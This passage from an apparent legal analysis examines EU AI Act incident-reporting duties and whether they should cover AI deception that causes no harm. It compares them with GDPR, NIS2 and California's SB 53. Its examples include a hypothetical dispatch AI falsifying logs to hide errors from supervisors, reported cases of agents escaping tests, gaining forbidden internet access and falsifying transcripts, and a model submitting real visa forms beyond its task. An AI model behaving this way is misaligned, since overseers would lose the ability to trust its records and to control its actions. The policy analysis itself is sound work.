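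Suspending the system could itself be dangerous. If call-takers need two more minutes to rank each call by hand, callers may wait longer than they did with the faulty system. Article 26(5) makes no exception for this. It also sets no deadline for suspending the system, so the ambulance service could reasonably argue that it may bring in extra staff first. Keeping the system running for months under closer supervision would be harder to justify.

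Importers and distributors have similar duties. A distributor that has sold a high-risk system must immediately inform the authorities if the system presents a risk and the distributor has reason to think it breaks the Act's requirements.

### Monitoring data stays with the provider

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, so that they can check whether the systems still comply with the Act. The duty applies even when nothing has gone wrong, and it covers harmless faults as well as harmful ones. But the provider does not have to send the results to anyone.

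An authority can obtain some of this information by asking for it. Under Article 21, a provider that receives a reasoned request must hand over the documents that show its system complies and any logs under its control. Providers and deployers must normally keep those logs for at least six months. If an authority learns of the false entries a year later, the relevant logs may no longer exist.

To detect a false log, the company would have to compare a sample of entries with other evidence, such as recordings of the calls. Article 72 allows this, because the data may come from deployers or "other sources". If the comparison shows that the system hides dangerous rankings, the company becomes aware of a risk and must report it under Article 20(2).

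The European Commission was originally due to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. The July 2026 amendments instead give it until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template, which is only three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

### For general-purpose models, the AI Office has to ask

The provider of a general-purpose model has no duty equivalent to Article 20(2). Instead, Article 91 allows the Commission, acting through the AI Office, to request the provider's documentation and "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The Commission does not need evidence of harm to make a request, but it must state the purpose and set a deadline. It can fine a provider that ignores the request.

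According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information". The title could mislead because Article 75a(3) lets a company decline to answer a "simple request" about an AI *system* the AI Office supervises, while Article 91, which concerns models, contains no such option.

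This power can reach events that no provider has to report. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about all instances in which models had breached containment when it requested information on the 2026 incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The answer would include a model that escaped from a test and did nothing further, even though it caused no listed harm. It would not need to include a model that deceived its testers without leaving the test environment, unless the AI Office also asked about that.

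The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that began work in 2026, contributed questions to those requests. Under Article 90 it can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". It must give reasons, but it does not have to show that the risk has led to harm. The Commission may then investigate, including by evaluating the model under Article 92. The panel does not have to send an alert, and the Commission's account of its November meeting does not mention one.

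In version 1, the false entries might come from the general-purpose model the company built its system on. A tendency to falsify records in a model that thousands of companies use could be a risk at Union level, though a fault in one ambulance service would hardly be. The dispatch company may complain to the AI Office under Article 89 if it thinks the model's provider has infringed the Act. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply any information it considers relevant within 30 days.

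### Data breaches and cybersecurity incidents

Three other EU laws require reports to different authorities. The European Commission says in its draft guidance that these reports may overlap with AI Act reports and that it will explain later how they relate.

Article 33 of the GDPR, as adopted in 2016, requires an organisation to notify the data protection authority of a "personal data breach", within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. A personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. In November 2025, the Commission proposed raising the threshold to a high risk and extending the deadline to 96 hours.

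**NIS2**, the cybersecurity directive, defines an incident as an event "compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or services. An organisation covered by the directive must report any incident that has caused or could cause severe operational disruption or financial loss for itself, or considerable damage to others. It must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

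Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report "actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents" that affect their products' security, according to the European Commission's page on reporting under the Act. The first two deadlines are the same as under NIS2. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. An incident can be severe even if it is only capable of weakening a product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions.

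For version 1, the answer under all three laws depends largely on how the system falsified the log. If it originally wrote a false reason, the entry is inaccurate, but nobody has breached the security of the data. Accuracy is not one of the four qualities NIS2 protects. Authenticity and integrity come closest, but authenticity usually means that data come from the stated source, and integrity usually means that nobody has improperly changed them. A false entry that came from the dispatch system can satisfy both.

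If the system first recorded the true reason and later overwrote it without permission, it has damaged the integrity of stored data. The ambulance service might then have to notify the data protection authority, because the log contains health information about identifiable callers. It might also have to report under NIS2 if it is large enough to be covered, since hidden errors in emergency dispatch could cause considerable damage. The company that makes the software might have to report a severe incident under the Cyber Resilience Act. That act's reporting rules also cover older products, so the company would not be exempt because it sold the system years ago.

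The distinction makes little sense to the supervisor, because both kinds of entry are equally misleading. It exists because these laws were written to protect data and computer systems, not to make AI systems report their reasons truthfully.

When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, these laws often require someone other than the agent's developer to report it. Suppose an agent gets in through an unknown weakness in database software. The database's manufacturer would have to report the weakness, and the company the agent broke into might have to report a data breach. It is unclear whether an agent that nobody told to attack counts as a "malicious actor", but a manufacturer that sees only the intrusion would be wise to report it.

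### The duties compared

| Duty | Trigger | Who must tell whom | Is harm needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (for comparison) | A serious incident | Provider tells the market surveillance authority | Yes, a listed harm |
| AI Act, Article 20(2) | The provider becomes aware that its high-risk system "presents a risk" | Provider tells the market surveillance authority and any certification body | No |
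| AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer has "reason to consider" that normal use may result in such a risk | Deployer tells the provider or distributor, and the authority | No |
| AI Act, Article 72 | None, because monitoring is continuous | Nobody, unless an authority asks | No |
| AI Act, Article 90 | The scientific panel has "reason to suspect" a concrete risk at Union level | The panel may alert the AI Office | No |
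| AI Act, Article 91 | The AI Office requests information it needs to assess compliance | Provider of the general-purpose model tells the AI Office | No |
| GDPR, Article 33 | A personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The organisation responsible for the data tells the data protection authority | No, but a breach of security is |
| NIS2, Article 23 | An incident that has caused or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage | The affected organisation tells the national cybersecurity team or authority | No, but the incident must have happened |
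| Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident | Manufacturer tells the national cybersecurity team and, normally, the EU's cybersecurity agency | No, but exploitation or an incident must have happened |

### What applies before December 2027

Articles 20 and 26 are among the postponed high-risk rules, so they do not bind anyone yet. Like Article 73, Article 72 formally applies but has had no practical effect so far. Articles 90 and 91 have applied since 2 August 2026.

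Article 79 has also applied since that date, and it covers any AI system that presents a risk. If someone told an authority about the false log today, the authority could already evaluate the dispatch system. But it would have little to test the system against, because the requirements on logging and human oversight do not apply yet.

General product law does not fill this gap. Article 4 of Regulation 2019/1020 requires certain companies to inform the authorities when they have reason to believe that a product presents a risk, but only if the product falls under one of the laws on a list, such as those on toys and radio equipment. Lawmakers did not add the AI Act to that list.

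### What remains uncovered

Even after 2027, Article 20(2) will not cover systems outside the high-risk class. If an AI office assistant falsely tells its users that it has checked a document, its provider does not have to tell an authority unless a serious risk arises under another law or a data breach occurs. The same is true for the provider of a high-risk system whose deception is too rare or trivial to create an unacceptable risk.

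The gap is wider for general-purpose models, because the AI Office learns of most harmless conduct only if it asks the right question or the provider volunteers the information. For example, the messages that OpenAI's agents left on the German wiki did not come from a high-risk system, and there is no sign that they involved a personal data breach. A request about containment would probably cover them, since the agents had gained forbidden internet access, but OpenAI did not need such a request to know about them.

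All the duties to volunteer information also depend on someone discovering the problem, as the auditor did in version 1.

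## Should the duty be widened to cover harmless deception?

There is a good case for extending the duty to deception that hides an AI system's errors from the people who oversee it, especially for general-purpose models. Bringing back near misses in general would produce many more reports for less benefit. Either change would need new legislation, because the European Commission cannot create a reporting duty through guidance.

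### Would authorities receive too many reports?

The main argument for the present limit is in paragraph 25 of the European Commission's draft guidance. The guidance describes the focus on serious incidents as a filter, without which authorities could receive reports that "do not require any action or awareness". An authority must read each report and also act on it within seven days.

Near misses could greatly outnumber harms. Suppose the ambulance service in the dispatch example receives 300 calls a day and the system ranks 2.5% of them wrongly, or about 2,740 a year. If one in ten of those wrong rankings could have caused serious harm and one in 200 did, the company would have to report about 14 events a year under the present definition and about 274 under a wider one. An authority might find a fatal pattern harder to see among 274 reports than among 14.

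Supporters of a wider duty can reply that if many errors come from one fault, the provider can treat them as one malfunction and send one report. Under Article 87(9) of the Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers may send periodic summaries of similar incidents if the coordinating authority agrees. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis of American state laws, similarly suggests letting AI companies anonymise and combine their reports. Combined reporting works well for a recurring fault, but less well for a company whose systems fail in many unrelated ways.

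### Could providers apply a wider test?

A provider that fails to report can face a fine in the millions, so it should be able to tell from the text what the law requires. Whether a harmless error *might* have killed someone is partly a matter of opinion, unlike whether a caller died. "Might" also sets no minimum probability, so a chance of one in 10,000 would arguably be enough.

The present test is not very clear either. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted broad industry criticism of undefined or vague terms in the definition. A provider also often cannot find out what happened to a caller after an ambulance came late, but it can compare a log entry with a recording of the call. In that respect, a test for false entries would be easier to apply than a test for harm.

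Defenders of the present limit can answer that "deception" is vague too. Arnold and Llerena call it notoriously hard to define, especially if it depends on what an AI agent intended. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by referring to materially false information instead of intentions, but ordinary bugs would then count as well.

### Early warning and luck

The strongest argument for widening the duty is that the European Commission wants it to "detect risks early", yet a provider reports only after a listed harm. Arnold and Llerena argue that if companies report only massive damage or loss of life, officials learn little they would not have heard anyway. Their criticism is weaker in the EU, because a single death is enough to require a report, and a death after a late ambulance may never reach the news as an AI incident.

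Whether harm follows can also be a matter of luck. Suppose two companies sell equally faulty dispatch systems to two ambulance services. Each system's log hides 200 wrong rankings, and each hidden error has a one in 200 chance of killing the caller, independently of the others. The probability that nobody dies in a given city is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 36.7%. The probability that someone dies in exactly one of the two cities is

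2 × 0.367 × 0.633 = 0.46.

There is therefore almost an even chance that one company has a death to report and the other does not, although their systems have the same fault. Bastians and Herbosch refer to luck in the title of their article on the Hugging Face attack.

One reply is that the law often makes duties depend on outcomes. A driver who runs a red light may have to report it if there is a collision, but not if the junction is empty. Luck also tends to matter less when a system is widely used. If ten ambulance services used the same faulty system, there would be about a one in 23,000 chance that nobody died in any of the ten cities, so the authority would almost certainly receive a report.

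But that report comes only after at least one person has died, and ten die on average if nobody fixes the fault in time. Chance also does not average out for rare events, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test.

### Do the risk-based duties already fill the gap?

For high-risk systems, they largely do. Once Article 20(2) applies, the dispatch company will have to report a dangerous system even if no caller has been harmed. In version 1, where no call was delayed, a wider incident duty would mainly add a fixed outer deadline and a notification to the Commission.

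This reply fails for general-purpose models, because their providers have no equivalent duty and the AI Office has to ask them for information. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes the same gap, in which unintended behaviour without a concrete consequence has "no obvious reporting clock", though the article's headline conflicts with Euractiv's reporting.

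### Would companies stop looking?

If a company must report every deception it finds, it has a reason to look less carefully. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* explains that a reporting system can aim to learn from failures or to hold companies responsible for them, and that these aims often require opposite designs. The prospect of a fine makes companies more accountable but discourages them from volunteering what they know.

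The present duty has a similar weakness, because a provider that never audits its logs will also miss deaths that the false entries helped to cause. Article 72 limits the problem for high-risk systems by requiring providers to monitor them. GovAI recommends piloting "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports. Lawmakers could, for example, rule out fines for faults that a provider promptly reports itself, but keep them for concealment.

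### What respondents asked for in 2025

The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* gave respondents 500 characters to explain why they disagreed with an example, which left little room for arguments about the definition. According to *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance* (Pandit, 2025), the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, published a longer version of its answers because of this limit.

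Industry groups mostly wanted a narrower or clearer duty. BSA (2025), which represents software companies, asked for a proportionate definition of a serious incident. AFME, the banking association, wanted quantitative criteria for causation and a "report once" principle. It could not think of an incident that existing rules on digital resilience, data protection and product cybersecurity would miss, other than one affecting fundamental rights. It is doubtful that those rules would catch deception, because a credit scoring system can give a false reason for a score without anyone breaching data security.

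Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), researchers at the Cooperative AI Foundation and the University of Cambridge, also asked for a wider duty, but their main concern was causation. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, they argue that the Commission assumes one system causes each incident. Their example is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other until prices rose without explicit coordination. They asked the Commission to recognise that interaction between systems can cause unexpected behaviour, and to include harm that builds up over many events.

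They also want users, researchers and whistleblowers to be able to report incidents. That would help especially with deception, because a provider may be the last to notice that its system has misled someone. But the Commission could not meet all of these requests by rewriting the guidelines, because the guidelines will not become legally binding, contrary to what the article says.

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of several tests, GovAI asked for mandatory reporting to include near misses, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Neither AFME in its response nor Fernández Ashman and colleagues in their article ask for near misses to become reportable.

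### California's clause on deception

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, is the obvious model for a duty that names deception. It requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The other, as set out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), applies when a frontier model turns to "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" in order to defeat that developer's controls or monitoring. The clause has several limits:

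- The deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
- It must happen "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".
- A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- A frontier model is one whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

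According to the committee, California's legislators narrowed the bill before passing it by limiting certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". They kept deception as a category that requires no harm, whereas the EU's lawmakers removed possible harm from their definition altogether.

The same clause appears in section 1107 of the California Labor Code, where it helps determine which employees the whistleblower rules protect. That version refers to any "foundation model", a broader class than frontier models.

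None of the four versions of the dispatch example would meet California's clause. The system deceives a supervisor at an ambulance service, not the developer of a frontier model, and its errors would be unlikely to kill more than 50 people in one incident. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena also doubted that the Hugging Face attack met every condition. They noted that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Outside researchers have since found falsified transcripts, which makes deception easier to prove. But Arnold and Llerena considered the catastrophic-risk requirement the hardest to meet.

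Their broader criticism is that a developer may have to investigate whether conduct was deceptive or increased a risk, although a report is supposed to produce that information. They would make deception sufficient but not necessary for a report. Fischer and Presta point out that New York and Illinois have nevertheless chosen essentially the same definition, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours, for laws that take effect at the beginning of 2027.

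California can require reports of harmless conduct without imposing much of a burden because the reports are simple. They contain the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. They are exempt from the state's public records law, and the maximum civil penalty under the act is $1 million. Reporting under Article 73 is more burdensome because it also requires an investigation, a risk assessment and corrective action. If the EU adopted a similar deception clause, it would make sense to adopt the short form too.

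### Restoring "might have led or might lead"

The European Parliament and the Council would have to adopt this change, on a proposal from the Commission. The Commission can amend some parts of the Act on its own, such as the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, but not the definitions in Article 3. Because the Commission also applies Article 3(49) to general-purpose models, the new wording would probably extend the duty in Article 55 too.

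The old wording would make version 1 reportable if the false entries hid wrong rankings. It would also cover version 2, in which the ambulance came late but the caller recovered unaided, and a great many trivial errors, especially under point (c), on fundamental rights.

Lawmakers could reduce the number of reports by writing "is likely to lead" instead, much as they did for widespread infringements. If each hidden error has a one in 200 chance of causing a death, a log that hides 200 wrong rankings has a 63% chance of leading to at least one death. If the false entries are spread at random and hide only five wrong rankings, the chance is about 2.5%. The word "likely" would therefore separate dangerous concealment from occasional false entries, but providers would have to estimate the chances.

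### Naming deceptive conduct

Widening the duty would also require an amendment by Parliament and the Council. California's clause would need changes to work for high-risk systems. A European version could cover any system that gives its provider, its deployer or an authority materially false information about its own operation, and so hides errors they could otherwise correct. Deception should be a separate ground for reporting, because if lawmakers added it to the four listed harms, a provider would have to decide whether an incident "leads to" deception, when the deception is usually the incident itself.

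The condition about hidden errors is important because some false statements by AI systems are routine. At the 2.1% rate that OpenAI measured for GPT-5's reasoning responses, a million responses would include 21,000 deceptive ones. Lawmakers should also keep California's exception for tests designed to provoke deception, because without it the companies that test most thoroughly would have the most to report.

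A deception clause would still miss some conduct that authorities may want to know about. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to complete a practice copy of an American visa form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them.

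The model pursued its task in a way nobody had approved, but that is not obviously deception. It is hardly a near miss either, because it is unclear which of the four listed harms 20 incomplete visa applications might have caused. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Hoefer notes that a White House task force then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A rule that broad would cover the visa applications, but it would need a much clearer definition of "incident" before anyone could fairly be fined under it.

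### Changing only the guidance

The Commission can change its guidance alone, and more quickly than lawmakers can amend the Act, since it has not yet published a final version. But it cannot lawfully use guidance to make near misses reportable. The Commission once withdrew a proposed directive on pension funds after negotiations in the Council failed, then issued a communication with similar content. In *France v Commission* (1997), the Court of Justice annulled the communication because it imposed new obligations that the Commission had no power to create. Guidance that restored "might have led" could be challenged on the same ground, because lawmakers removed those words.

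The Commission could still do several useful things:

- invite voluntary reports of near misses and of deception that hides errors
- advise providers not to rely on a falsified log when they decide whether anyone suffered harm
- drop the requirement in paragraph 26 that an infringement of fundamental rights must be on a large scale.

It could also adopt the argument that a system infringes the rules on human oversight when it deceives its supervisor. That would bring the more serious forms of version 1 within point (c) without an amendment, but a court might well reject the argument.

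Companies will file few voluntary reports if they fear that authorities will use the reports as evidence. The Commission cannot promise that national authorities will be lenient. It has more room to promise leniency for general-purpose models, because it imposes those fines itself.

### The four versions under each wording

The table is based on the assumption that lawmakers add each new wording to the present definition, so versions 3 and 4 remain reportable under every wording. The log contains false entries in all four versions.

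| Wording | Version 1: no delay | Version 2: late ambulance, full recovery | Version 3: death | Version 4: low rankings for a minority district | What else it would sweep in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present text | Probably not | No | Yes | Very probably | Nothing new |
| "might have led or might lead" | Yes, if the entries hid wrong rankings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most wrong rankings, and many errors in recruitment tools |
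| "is likely to lead" | Yes, if the entries hid many dangerous errors | Only if serious harm was likely | Yes | Very probably | Dangerous faults that someone finds before they cause harm |
| California's clause, unchanged | No | No | Yes | Very probably | Deception of developers by the largest models, if it shows catastrophic risk |
| Deception that hides errors from overseers | Yes, if the entries hid errors | Yes, if the log hid the error | Yes | Yes | Logging bugs with the same effect |
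| New guidance only | Voluntary report | Voluntary report | Yes | Yes, with less doubt about scale | Significant rights infringements that affect few people |

The clause on hidden errors fits the problem best. It covers the dangerous form of version 1 without requiring providers to report every late ambulance, and they can check most of its conditions against their own records. Since Article 20(2) will already cover much of this for high-risk systems, lawmakers could start by adding the clause only to Article 55.

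### How the Article 112 review could start a change

Article 112 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the system of supervision and governance needs amendments to make it more effective. By 2 August 2029, the Commission must report on the Act as a whole and, where appropriate, propose amendments. Under Article 112(10), it must also propose changes when necessary, taking account of developments in technology. Article 66 separately allows the AI Board, made up of Member State representatives, to evaluate incident reporting.

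The 2028 evaluation will probably come too early to settle the question for high-risk systems, because Article 73 will have had practical effect for only eight months. The Commission can learn from incident reports how often systems cause harm, but not how many near misses or harmless deceptions providers left out. To count those, it would need other information, such as the monitoring data that providers keep under Article 72 or the companies' answers to the AI Office's questions.

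The Commission can propose an amendment at any time, without waiting for either deadline. It proposed the last set of changes in November 2025, and they entered into force eight months later. Lawmakers hurried then because the high-risk rules were about to apply, so a new reporting duty would probably take longer.
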